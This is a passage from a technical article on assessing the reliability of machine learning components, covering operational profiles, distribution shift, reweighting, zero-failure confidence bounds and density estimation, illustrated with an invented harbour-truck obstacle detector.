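# Operational profiles, distribution shift and conservative Bayesian reliability claims for machine learning

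## What a measured error rate does and does not say

A reliability claim about a piece of software is a statement of how often it will fail in use, together with the evidence for it. Engineers have long had to make such claims for the computers that shut down nuclear reactors, and software reliability engineering is the statistical discipline that developed around this task. Reliability claims are now also needed for machine learning components, which are programs that get their behaviour from examples rather than from written rules. Developers usually report an error rate for such a component, which they calculate by running it on a set of test inputs and dividing the number of wrong outputs by the number of inputs. This rate is an average over those inputs, so if the component is used where difficult inputs are more common, it will fail more often even though the component itself has not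 changed.

Much of the field deals with describing the inputs a component will meet, working out what test results imply for those inputs, and noticing when the inputs have changed. Tests alone can rarely demonstrate the very low failure rates that safety requires, so assessors also draw on what they knew before testing. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to do that. To avoid overstating reliability, it starts from the least favourable prior belief consistent with what the assessor can justify.

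### Demands, oracles and profiles

A *demand* is one occasion on which the component must give a correct output. For a reactor protection system, it is a plant incident that should trigger a shutdown; for an image classifier, it is one image. The *oracle* is the procedure for deciding whether an output was a failure, such as checking it against a written specification or a human label. Oracles make mistakes, so a component can fail without the oracle detecting it.

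The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the demands the component will meet in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) traces the notion to Musa's 1993 work. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, and the operational profile adds how often each condition occurs.

These pieces combine into the *failure probability per demand* (pfd), the chance that the component fails on a demand drawn at random from a stated operational profile. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) writes it as a sum over all possible demands x:

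pfd = Σ p(x) · I(x)

Here p(x) is the frequency of demand x in the operational profile, and I(x) is 1 if the component fails on x and 0 otherwise. One can read the result as the long-run share of failures among independently drawn demands.

For a classifier, where one input is one demand, the pfd is called the *probability of misclassification per input* (pmi). *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines it the same way as the pfd, but with an integral instead of a sum, since images and sensor readings vary more or less continuously.

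A frozen classifier typically gives the same answer to the same image every time, so the uncertainty lies in which image comes next and in the assessor's ignorance of which images it gets wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, concludes that two users who run the same program can face different failure probabilities, because one often meets inputs on which it fails and the other rarely does. A pfd is therefore incomplete without a stated profile.

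The definition of failure matters just as much. A binary classifier can raise a false alarm or miss a real case, and its pmi is the sum of the probabilities of these two errors. An assessor who cares only about misses has to say so and choose the demand accordingly.

### The harbour truck

Suppose a driverless truck in a harbour has an obstacle detector. A demand is one encounter with an obstacle, and a failure is a miss. False alarms, where the truck brakes for nothing, would need a separate claim. The detector's developers tested it mostly by day and in dry weather, but the harbour is darker and wetter in winter. The figures below are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any such claim.

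| Condition | Miss rate | Share of test encounters | Share of winter encounters | Contribution to test rate | Contribution to winter rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.1% | 70% | 40% | 0.070% | 0.040% |
| Day, wet | 0.2% | 15% | 20% | 0.030% | 0.040% |
| Night, dry | 0.4% | 12% | 25% | 0.048% | 0.100% |
| Night, wet | 2% | 3% | 15% | 0.060% | 0.300% |
| All | | 100% | 100% | 0.208% | 0.480% |

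Each condition's contribution to the overall miss rate is its own miss rate times its share of encounters. The developers would report a miss rate of 0.21%, which is correct for their tests. In the winter harbour, the same detector misses 0.48% of obstacles, more than twice that rate. Wet nights account for most of the winter misses, even though they make up only 15% of winter encounters.

Real detectors do vary this much between conditions, and probably more. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes, then ran them on images of fog, rain, snow and night. Their accuracy measure, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, fell by up to 62.90% at night relative to clear weather. The clear and bad-weather images come from two different collections, so the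 weather was not the only thing that changed, and their claim that the design isolates the effect of the environment is too strong. The night set was also small, at 487 images. Despite these limitations, the direction of the result is hard to doubt.

### Which changes reweighting can repair

The truck's winter is a case of *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs change in frequency while the correct output for each input stays the same. A common example, given in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when the correct label for an obstacle is still "obstacle".

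Within limits, reweighting can correct the estimate for this kind of shift. The assessor gives each test outcome an *importance weight*, which is the frequency of that kind of input in operation divided by its frequency in the test data. For the truck, the weights are 0.57 for dry days (40/70), 1.33 for wet days, 2.08 for dry nights and 5 for wet nights. The weighted average of the test outcomes estimates the winter error rate without new tests.

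If the developers had collected no wet-night encounters, they would have had no miss rate to weight for that condition. Even at 3% of the data, a campaign of 3,000 encounters includes only 90 on wet nights, with about two expected misses, and the largest part of the winter estimate would rest on those two. The correction also assumes that the miss rate *within* each condition is the same in the test data and in operation. If wet winter nights bring sleet and the wet nights in the test data had only drizzle, 2% is the wrong rate to use.

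*Label shift* is a change in how common the classes are, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates its effect on a classifier that searches satellite radar images for internal solitary waves, which travel below the ocean surface and leave bands of rough and smooth water above. Experts then check the scenes it flags. On a test set with equal numbers of wave and non-wave scenes, 99.6% of the flagged scenes contained a wave. In the archive, about one scene in twenty contains a wave, and on a test set with that proportion, 92.7% of the scenes that the same model flagged at the same threshold contained one.

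The model flags 82.7% of the real waves and wrongly flags 0.34% of the other scenes, and neither rate depends on the class mix. But when wave-free scenes outnumber waves by nineteen to one, even a 0.34% rate produces a noticeable number of false alarms. The assessor can therefore calculate the second precision figure from the first without retraining or retesting the model. Although precision falls, the pmi improves from about 8.8% on the balanced set to 1.2% on the realistic one, because most of the model's errors are missed waves and waves have become rare. Whether the shift made the classifier better or worse depends on whether a demand is a scene in the archive or a flagged scene that an expert reviews.

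After the same classifier went into service, experts adjudicated 41,906 images between 22 July and 28 August 2026. Precision had fallen from 0.927 to 0.794, and recall, the share of real waves that the model flags, from 0.827 to 0.669. The model had become worse at telling waves from everything else. The class mix cannot explain the decline, because about 19% of the adjudicated images held a wave, far more than one in twenty, and reweighting the sealed test result to that mix would predict a precision of about 0.98.

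The size of the drop in performance is uncertain because the adjudicated images are not a random sample of the stream. The review queue favours scenes that the model scores highly, which would concentrate its false alarms among the images that experts see, so some of the lost precision may be due to this selection. But the same selection should raise measured recall, and recall fell. An earlier check also suggests a real decline, since precision at the one-in-twenty mix was already down to 0.810 on 11,843 scenes that experts had verified shortly after the developers froze the test data. Other models have also done worse on newly collected data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts that when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet image collection in 2019, established models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version, although their ranking stayed the same.

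*Concept shift* is a change in the correct output for the same input. For example, the harbour authority might decide that loose tarpaulins on the roadway, which trucks used to drive over, now count as obstacles. The images and their frequencies stay the same, but some outputs that used to be correct are now failures. Reweighting the test results doesn't help because some of the old labels are now wrong, so somebody has to judge the outputs again.

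A similar but distinct case appears in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025), which studies models that detect vulnerabilities in code. Analysts may label a piece of code safe and discover a vulnerability only later. When the experimenters added such code to the test set under its old "safe" labels, measured precision dropped because the models correctly flagged some of it as vulnerable. The code had been vulnerable all along, so the error was in the oracle. An assessor can't tell from a record of changing labels alone which of the two cases has occurred.

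### What a run without failures supports

The miss rates so far were known, but in practice an assessor has to infer them. For a safety function, the usual evidence is a run of tests with no failures. Zero failures in N tests makes a large pfd hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the pfd is zero.

If the pfd is q, the chance of passing one test is 1 − q, and the chance of passing N independent tests is (1 − q)^N. The assessor picks a small probability α, say 5%, and solves

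(1 − q)^N = α

for q. Any pfd above that value would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the assessor rejects it. The solution is the upper confidence bound at level 1 − α, and a good approximation to it is ln(1/α)/N. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work an example with N = 3,000, which gives a bound of about 0.1% at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence the same 0.1% takes about 4,600 tests. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain went through 5,000 simulated demands in support of a claim at this level.

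With a true miss rate of 0.21% under the test mix, the harbour detector should miss about six obstacles in 3,000 encounters, and its chance of missing none is roughly one in 500.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, attaches five conditions to the bound:

1. The distribution of the test data equals the distribution of demands in operation.
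2. The test runs are statistically independent of each other.
3. An adequate mechanism exists to detect any failure that occurs.
4. There are more than 100 test cases.
5. No failure occurs during the tests.

A reactor protection system can meet most of these conditions. It resets after every shutdown, so each test starts from the same state, and the oracle is simple because every simulated incident should shut the reactor down. If a test fails, the engineers correct the software and restart the test count from zero.

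The assumptions behind the bound are much harder to justify for a camera-based detector. Successive images of one container in one rainstorm are hardly independent tests, and that dependence has to be treated separately. The oracle is often a person who drew boxes on images, perhaps in a hurry, so some labels may be wrong. The test distribution also stops matching the operational one when winter comes. If an improved detector passes 3,000 encounters in the developers' mix, the 0.1% bound holds only for that mix. The bound for the winter harbour is higher, by an amount that depends on how few of the tests fell on wet nights.

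IEC 61508 is less strict about matching the test distribution to the operational one than its reputation suggests. Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, compares four cases from the guidance on statistical testing in Annex D of Part 7. Two call for the operational distribution, one for a uniform random spread over the input space, and one for equal testing of each program property. The last two support a pfd for actual use only if the inputs in use happen to be distributed the same way. The published edition dates from 2010. IEC (2026) lists a third edition of Part 7 with a revised Annex D and a vote closing on 13 November 2026.

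### Confidence in a bound and confidence in a claim

The 95% in the bound describes the test procedure. If the pfd were 0.1%, 3,000 demands would pass without a failure only one time in twenty. The 95% is not the probability that the pfd is below 0.1%, because the bound does not account for how likely different pfd values were before the test.

Posterior confidence is the assessor's probability that a claim is true after seeing the test results, and calculating it requires a prior confidence. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the assessor starts with a probability distribution over a classifier's false-positive and false-negative rates, updates it on operational evidence, and may end with a statement such as 90% confidence that accuracy exceeds 0.999.

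Two assessors can compute the same confidence bound and still differ in how sure they are that the pfd is below it. Suppose they agree that a detector's pfd is either 0.05% or 0.2%. One thinks the two values equally likely, and the other, who has seen the supplier's earlier products, puts 95% on the worse one. Both then see the detector pass 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and both compute a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, the first is now 98.9% sure that the pfd is below 0.1%, but the second is only 83% sure. Anyone who quotes "95% confidence" in a safety argument has to make clear whether it is a confidence level or a posterior probability and, if it is a posterior probability, where the prior came from.

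### Tests that hunt for faults

The bound also assumes tests of a particular kind. Most testing is instead meant to find failures so that engineers can fix them, and they rightly favour hard and suspicious cases. The number of faults they find is a poor guide to the failure rate. The classic evidence is Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

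Tests designed to find faults can still be used to estimate an error rate if the assessor knows how they were chosen. Suppose the harbour team collects 1,000 encounters in each of the four conditions, which gives wet nights a far larger share than they have in any harbour. The team should expect 1, 2, 4 and 20 misses, or 27 in 4,000. This raw rate of 0.68% describes neither the developers' mix nor the winter one, but weighting the same outcomes by how often each condition occurs in each mix gives 0.21% and 0.48% on average. The team also has twenty wet-night misses to study, where 3,000 encounters in the developers' mix would have produced about two. The weighting works because the team drew its encounters at random within each condition. If an engineer instead picks the hardest scenes by hand, such as a black container on wet asphalt with one lamp out, the result can't be weighted because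 nobody knows how often such a scene occurs in the harbour.

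## Describing operational use as a list of conditions with frequencies

Someone has to choose the conditions in a mix like the harbour truck's winter mix, estimate how often each one occurs, and say how uncertain those estimates are.

### From operations to conditions

John Musa of Bell Laboratories set out the classic procedure for building an operational profile in 1993. It has five levels. The engineer lists the types of customer that buy the system, the types of user each customer has, the modes they run it in (normal traffic and overload, for example), the functions they need in each mode, and the operations that carry out each function. The engineer then gives each item a share of its level and multiplies the shares down the levels to get the probability of each operation.

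Later versions are shorter and begin with whatever starts an operation, which *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999) divides into users, external systems and the system itself. Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, uses the example of a call-forwarding service. A subscriber enters the numbers to forward to, the telephone network delivers an incoming call, and the service audits its own database. The engineer lists the operations for each initiator, has an expert review the list, estimates how often each operation occurs, and divides each rate by the total. A list usually has 20 to several hundred operations and takes about half an hour of staff time per operation.

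An obstacle detector's demands come from its surroundings, not from a user. Musa's upper levels still matter, because the terminal operator decides how many trucks work the night shift and so helps to set the share of night encounters. For dividing use into operations, Williams suggests that two operations should differ by more than 100 lines of code, so that testing each is likely to reveal different faults. This rule does not work for a neural network, which runs the same code on every image, so the assessor has to divide the images by how hard they are for the model.

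The design domain is a natural first place to look for conditions. ISO 34503, a standard for describing where automated vehicles may drive, separates it from the *target operational domain*, the set of real conditions the vehicle may meet. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, note that the target domain is often wider, and they compare test data only with the part of it inside the design domain. If the harbour detector's design domain excludes snow, the miss-rate claim covers only snow-free encounters. The frequencies of the snow-free conditions must then add up to 100%, and a separate argument has to show that the truck stops when it snows.

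A single design domain can have different operational profiles. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that drives in the same city all year. In its illustrative figures, adverse scenarios make up 14% of the car's driving in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer.

### How finely to divide

A list of conditions works well if the failure rate is roughly constant within each one. Suppose the harbour detector's 2% miss rate on wet nights is an average of 0.5% under floodlights and 5% in an unlit yard, with two thirds of the wet-night tests done under floodlights. If half of the winter's wet-night encounters happen in the unlit yard, the wet-night miss rate rises to 2.75% and the overall winter rate from 0.48% to 0.59%. The four frequencies in the profile are still correct, because only the mix of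 lighting within the wet-night condition has changed.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, choose conditions so that the demands within each are similarly difficult. Their case study shows that the assessor must also be able to sort a logged demand without knowing the right answer. They tested a chain of language models that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical, and divided the chemicals by whether the official record lists one statement or several. The models are supposed to find that record, so nobody could sort a log of new chemicals this way. They suggest using something visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule, as a proxy. For the truck, "obstacles that are hard to see" would be a poor condition for the same reason, whereas a clock and a rain gauge are enough to identify a wet night.

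Dividing operational use into more conditions protects against hidden shifts, but it can require far more tests. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) estimates the failure probability of a condition after t tests without a failure as 1/(2 + t). This is the average of the posterior distribution if the assessor considered every failure rate equally likely at the start. With one condition, it takes 9,998 tests to bring the estimate down to one in 10,000. With 200 equally frequent conditions, each needs that many, for a total of almost two million. The calculation treats each condition's failure rate as a separate unknown, so tests in one condition don't change the estimate for another. Splitting a condition is therefore worthwhile only if the failure rate probably varies within it and its mix of inputs could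 change.

### Where the frequencies come from

The best source for the frequencies is usually a log of the system, or a similar one, in use. Williams also suggests business records and, as a last resort, expert estimates. The Delphi method is one way to collect these estimates: experts answer separately, see each other's answers and revise their own. For road vehicles, traffic surveys and weather archives are also available.

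These archives seldom count encounters, the unit the profile uses. A weather station, for example, records hours. If trucks average four obstacles an hour over the harbour's winter working hours but meet only three an hour on wet nights, then wet nights that fill 20% of those hours account for 15% of encounters.

Separate sources also don't show how often conditions occur together. In the winter mix, 40% of encounters happen at night and 35% in the wet. Multiplying the two gives 14% for wet nights, close to the true 15%, but only because rain and darkness are nearly independent in this example. The two totals alone would allow any share of wet nights from 0% to 35%, and an overall miss rate from 0.26% to 0.78%.

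Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deal with this by stating which factors depend on which. They use five factors with two levels each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which makes 32 combinations. Specifying the frequency of each combination directly would take 31 numbers. They assume that weather and speed depend only on road type and that traffic depends only on time of day, which reduces the 31 numbers to eight. If a dependency they left out is real, some combinations will have the wrong frequency.

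Logs have problems of their own:

- **Selective recording.** A recorder that saves only encounters with hard braking will exaggerate difficult conditions. If trucks brake hard three times as often on wet nights, wet nights will fill about 35% of the saved log when their true share is 15%. A recorder that the detector itself triggers has the opposite fault, since a missed obstacle leaves no record. A condition in which the detector is almost blind will hardly appear in the log at all.
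- **Rare conditions.** A condition that makes up 1% of encounters has a 13% chance of being absent from a log of 200. At 0.5%, the chance is 37%.
- **Seasons.** A log from September describes September, and a log of a whole year describes an average that may not fit any month.
- **Clustering.** Six wet-night encounters may all come from one rainy shift, in which case they are closer to one observation than six.

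### Stating the uncertainty

Suppose the harbour has a September log of 200 encounters, 6 of them on wet nights. The design domain also includes fog, but the log contains no encounters in fog.

| Condition | Encounters | Share of log | Dirichlet estimate | Imprecise Dirichlet interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 130 | 65.0% | 63.9% | 64.4% to 65.3% |
| Day, wet | 36 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 17.8% to 18.8% |
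| Night, dry | 28 | 14.0% | 14.1% | 13.9% to 14.9% |
| Night, wet | 6 | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% to 4.0% |
| Fog | 0 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% to 1.0% |

The usual Bayesian method starts from a *Dirichlet prior*, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 100%. It works as if the assessor had added some imaginary encounters to the log. If condition k has m_k real encounters out of M, and a_k imaginary ones out of A, its estimated frequency is

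(m_k + a_k) / (M + A)

The fourth column of the table adds one imaginary encounter per condition. Another assessor might consult the weather archive and instead add ten imaginary encounters in total, with 15% of them on wet nights and 2% in fog. The wet-night estimate would hardly change, at 3.6%, but the fog estimate would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%. If the table's method were applied with fog split into light and dense fog, the total estimate for fog would rise to 1.0% without any new data.

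The *imprecise Dirichlet model* avoids choosing one prior. The assessor fixes only the total weight s of the imaginary encounters, typically 1 or 2, and lets them fall on the conditions in every possible way. The estimate for a condition is lowest when none of them fall on it and highest when all of them do:

lowest: m_k / (M + s)  highest: (m_k + s) / (M + s)

The last column uses s = 2. The formulas do not depend on the number of conditions, so splitting fog into two conditions no longer raises its total. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend this model because a single Dirichlet prior is hard to defend when the log is small. They did not try it on a real log, because they declared a profile for their case study.

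The interval of 3.0% to 4.0% for wet nights looks too narrow for six encounters because it covers only the choice of prior, and not the chance that another 200 encounters would have included three wet nights, or ten. To include both kinds of uncertainty, the assessor can calculate 95% credible intervals at the two extreme priors and use the outermost limits. This gives 1.1% to 7.0% for wet nights and 0% to 2.7% for fog. The single prior in the fourth column gives 1.4% to 6.3% for wet nights, so the small sample contributes much more uncertainty there than the choice of prior.

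None of these intervals contains 15%, the share that wet nights reach in winter. The intervals reflect uncertainty only about the period the log covers, so for another season the assessor needs other evidence, such as the weather archive.

An assessor can bound the failure rate by using the least favourable frequencies that the intervals allow. The same idea can guide testing. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process*, assume that the tester knows only a range for how often each module of a program will be used. The tester then chooses the next module to test to maximise reliability after release under the worst profile in that range. They also assume that the tester knows how many defects each module contains and that every repair is perfect, which is unrealistic for a learned component.

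### Measuring how far a test suite is from its target

The *total variation distance* between two profiles is half the sum of the absolute differences between their frequencies. It equals the largest difference between the two profiles in the probability of any group of conditions. For the harbour's test and winter mixes, it is (30 + 5 + 13 + 12)/2 = 30 percentage points, or 0.30.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use this distance to measure how representative a suite of driving scenarios is. They know the suite's frequencies exactly but have to estimate the target's frequencies from limited observations, so they combine the observed counts with a Dirichlet prior. They fix the prior's average frequencies and vary its total weight from 5 to 20 imaginary encounters, which gives an interval for the distance. For a synthetic suite of 1,600 scenarios over the 32 combinations, the distance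 ranges from 0.0011 to 0.0045, and they conclude that the suite is highly representative.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with how they built the suite. They oversampled difficult conditions, for example by giving urban roads 1.3 times their normal weight. This raises the urban share from 40% to about 46%, which alone puts the suite at a distance of 0.06 from their baseline profile, about fourteen times the largest distance they report. The reported distance also almost exactly doubles each time the weight of the prior doubles, as it would if the counts for the target domain had the same proportions as the suite and only the prior made the two differ. The example shows how the calculation works, but it is not evidence that an oversampled suite can be this close to its target.

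Even a correct distance doesn't measure how much the mismatch matters. Suppose one suite has 12 percentage points too few wet nights, another has 12 too few wet days, and dry days make up the difference in both. Both suites are 0.12 from their target, but the first understates the harbour detector's miss rate by 0.23 percentage points and the second by only 0.01. Oversampling is also harmless if the assessor reweights the results, so a large distance is a reason to look at the individual conditions rather than to reject the suite.

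### Re-planning tests as the profile changes

Once the system is in service, developers can use its log to update the profile and adjust the tests to match. In the method of Haensel and colleagues, every vehicle in a fleet reports its inputs, and the manufacturer adds the new counts for each condition to the earlier ones. The manufacturer then recalculates the failure estimate, the sum over conditions of p_i/(2 + t_i), where p_i is the frequency of condition i and t_i is its number of failure-free tests. For a fixed total number of tests, the sum is smallest when 2 + t_i is proportional to the square root of p_i.

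Suppose an improved harbour detector passes 3,000 tests, which the team has allocated for the developers' mix, with 1,441 on dry days, 666 on wet days, 596 on dry nights and 297 on wet nights. The estimated pfd is 0.10% under that mix and 0.15% under the winter mix. To bring the estimate back down, the method adds tests only in the conditions that have become more frequent. The team needs about 860 more failure-free tests, with 145 on wet days, 310 on dry nights and 405 on wet nights. The 0.10% is an average over the assessor's remaining uncertainty, so it is not an upper confidence bound.

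Haensel and colleagues tried the method in a simulation in which cars first drove in Lübeck, Germany, and then increasingly in Chandigarh, India. They grouped the cars' planned paths, speeds and positions into 200 conditions and considered failures after a tyre blowout. Their first strategy added enough tests to keep the risk estimate below a limit of one in 10,000. It added almost none while the cars stayed in Lübeck, many as the share of Chandigarh grew, and fewer again as the mix of the two cities settled. A second strategy added a fixed 200 tests to an initial 1.8 million, and the estimate eventually rose above the limit, but combining the two strategies kept it below.

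The limit is stated as a risk per demand that includes the chance of a blowout, about one in 3.3 million. Read that way, the limit would hold without any tests, so the 1.8 million tests make sense only if the limit applies to the risk of failure when a blowout occurs.

The method reacts slowly because it never discards old counts. If the harbour has logged 10,000 encounters by the end of September, 3% of them on wet nights, and the next 1,000 include 15%, the pooled estimate rises only to 4.1%. Haensel and colleagues leave weighting the data by age to future work. They also acknowledge that a condition with no counts gets a frequency of practically zero, and the plan then gives it no tests. If the harbour team instead set the frequency of fog to 1%, the upper end of its interval, fog would receive about 5% of the tests, because the allocation scales with the square root of the frequency.

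## Estimating the operational profile from images and sensor data

A clock and a rain gauge can sort the harbour truck's encounters into four conditions, but they don't record salt on the lens, glare from a floodlight or a container the same colour as the wet ground. The camera images do, so an assessor may want to estimate the profile from them directly. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the frequency of a *cell*, a small region around a real input within which the correct label stays the same, because they do not expect a sound frequency for every single input in practice.

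### Why pixel space is too large

Two camera images are almost never identical, so the assessor can't count how often each one occurs. The profile is instead a probability *density*, which is probability per unit of volume in a space with one axis for every number in the image. The frequency of images in a small cell of this space is roughly the density at the cell's centre times its volume.

*Kernel density estimation* builds a density from a log by placing a small bump on each logged point and adding up the bumps. For n points x_j in d dimensions, the estimate is

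p̂(x) = 1/(n·h^d) · Σ K((x − x_j)/h)

Here K is the shape of the bump and h, the bandwidth, is its width. If h is too small, the estimate has spikes at the logged points, and if it is too large, the estimate blurs real differences. With the best bandwidth and a smooth density, the squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)), so halving it takes 2^((d+4)/4) times as much data.

| Dimensions | Example | Extra data to halve the squared error |
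|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two sensor readings | 2.8 times |
| 8 | A short image code | 8 times |
| 16 | A longer image code | 32 times |
| 20 | A longer code still | 64 times |
| 3,072 | A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels | more than 10^231 times |

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a toy problem with two inputs, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* divides each axis into 250 parts, which gives 62,500 cells. Dividing eight axes the same way would give about 1.5 × 10^19 cells, and nearly all of them would contain no data.

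### A density in a compressed space

Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, since neighbouring pixels tend to change together. A *variational autoencoder* uses this to compress images. Its encoder network turns an image into a short list of numbers (its latent code), and its decoder network rebuilds the image from the code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution.

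The assessor trains the autoencoder, encodes every logged image, fits a kernel density to the codes and uses the density at each code as the relative frequency of that kind of image. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments* applies this method with 8 latent dimensions for handwritten digits and 16 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It also reduces images from a simulated underwater vehicle from 196,608 numbers each to 8. It uses the resulting frequencies to weight robustness measurements.

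This method assumes that the logged images follow the operational profile. Training data rarely do, because developers tend to balance the classes. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments* suggests assembling a separate operational dataset from the history of similar products, simulation and expert weighting. This is feasible partly because the images need no labels. If the logged images do follow the profile, a plain average over them already reflects how common each scene is, and weighting each image by its density would count that frequency twice.

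The estimated density also has its own error. For high-dimensional data, the published calculation leaves out this error on the assumption that it is small compared with the error from testing only some of the cells. That assumption needs checking at eight dimensions, where each halving of the density error takes eight times as much data.

### Likelihoods from generative models

A *normalizing flow* is a neural network that turns images into random noise by reversible steps, so the density of any image can be calculated exactly from the density of the noise and how much the steps stretch or squeeze space. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, can also give a density with some extra calculation. Either would seem to let us estimate the density of images without compressing them first.

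Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that a generative model can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Fewer bits mean a higher density, and over the 3,072 numbers in an image the gap amounts to a factor of about 10^994. A flow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher density.

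Poor training is not a sufficient explanation. Let P be the distribution of familiar images, Q that of unfamiliar ones and p_θ the model. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022:

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

The left side is the average log density of familiar images minus that of unfamiliar images. KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and H is entropy, roughly how varied and complex the images are. Even if the model fits P perfectly, the difference becomes negative when unfamiliar images are simple enough, because H(Q) is then much smaller than H(P). In the harbour, a frame of nearly uniform grey fog could get a very high density even though fog is rare.

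As Nalisnick and colleagues point out, the density at one image is a poor guide to how often images of that kind occur, unless it is added up over a region. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it will practically never occur because far more sequences have about 60 heads. An assessor could estimate how often fog occurs by generating many images from the model and counting the share that show it, but for a region as broad as fog it is simpler to count foggy frames in the log.

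Researchers have mostly studied this failure in order to detect unfamiliar inputs. They score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. In Kim and Yoon's tests, a flow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.0256 against house numbers, ranking the two almost perfectly backwards. They fixed this by adding noise to each image before the flow evaluated it, with more noise for images that a separate network, pretrained on general photographs, rated as less similar to the training set. This raised the score to 0.9915, but the pretrained network's similarity score alone reached 0.9954, and feeding the flow only the noise gave 0.9942. At least on this pair, the pretrained network supplied nearly all the useful information.

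Diffusion models have the same weakness. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared detectors on 12 pairs of image collections, and the diffusion model's likelihood averaged 0.584. A common alternative is to add noise to an image and measure how well the model restores it, but this can also rank images backwards, because a plain unfamiliar image may be easier to restore than a cluttered familiar one. The paper's own detector adds a measure of how strongly the model's internal features react to small changes in the image. It averaged 0.897, against 0.838 for the best earlier method, but scored only 0.544 on one pair, CIFAR-100 against celebrity faces. Its score only ranks images, so an assessor can't get a frequency from it.

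Likelihoods work better on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a pretrained vision model produces to summarise an image, but how well they work depends heavily on the model. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, fitted a diffusion model to embeddings of ImageNet photographs and tested it on four other collections. The average AUROC was 0.638 with embeddings from MAE, 0.872 with DINO and 0.932 with DINOv2. All three encoders learned from unlabelled images and produce 768 numbers per image.

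The scale of measurement alone can change which inputs look common. Suppose the density of winter encounters is 0.006 per lux at a light level of 10 lux and 0.002 per lux at 100 lux. On a natural logarithmic scale, the same data have densities of 0.06 and 0.2, so the brighter level looks more common. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) makes this point in general terms and shows that a density is an ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs if those inputs are spread evenly over the chosen space, a condition nobody can check in advance.

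### A classifier that estimates the weight directly

To reweight test results, the assessor needs only the importance weight, which is the ratio of the operational density to the test density. This ratio does not depend on the scale, because a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor. Estimating the two densities separately and then dividing is a poor method. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains that it performs badly in high dimensions and magnifies errors where the test density is near zero. For the truck, this happens in scenes that were rare in testing, such as wet nights.

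A classifier can estimate the ratio in one step. The assessor mixes n_test images from the test set with n_op images from the operational log and trains a classifier to output c(x), the probability that image x came from the log. By Bayes' rule, the ideal output is

c(x) = n_op·p_op(x) / (n_op·p_op(x) + n_test·p_test(x))

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator, and rearranging gives the weight:

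w(x) = p_op(x)/p_test(x) = (n_test/n_op) · c(x)/(1 − c(x))

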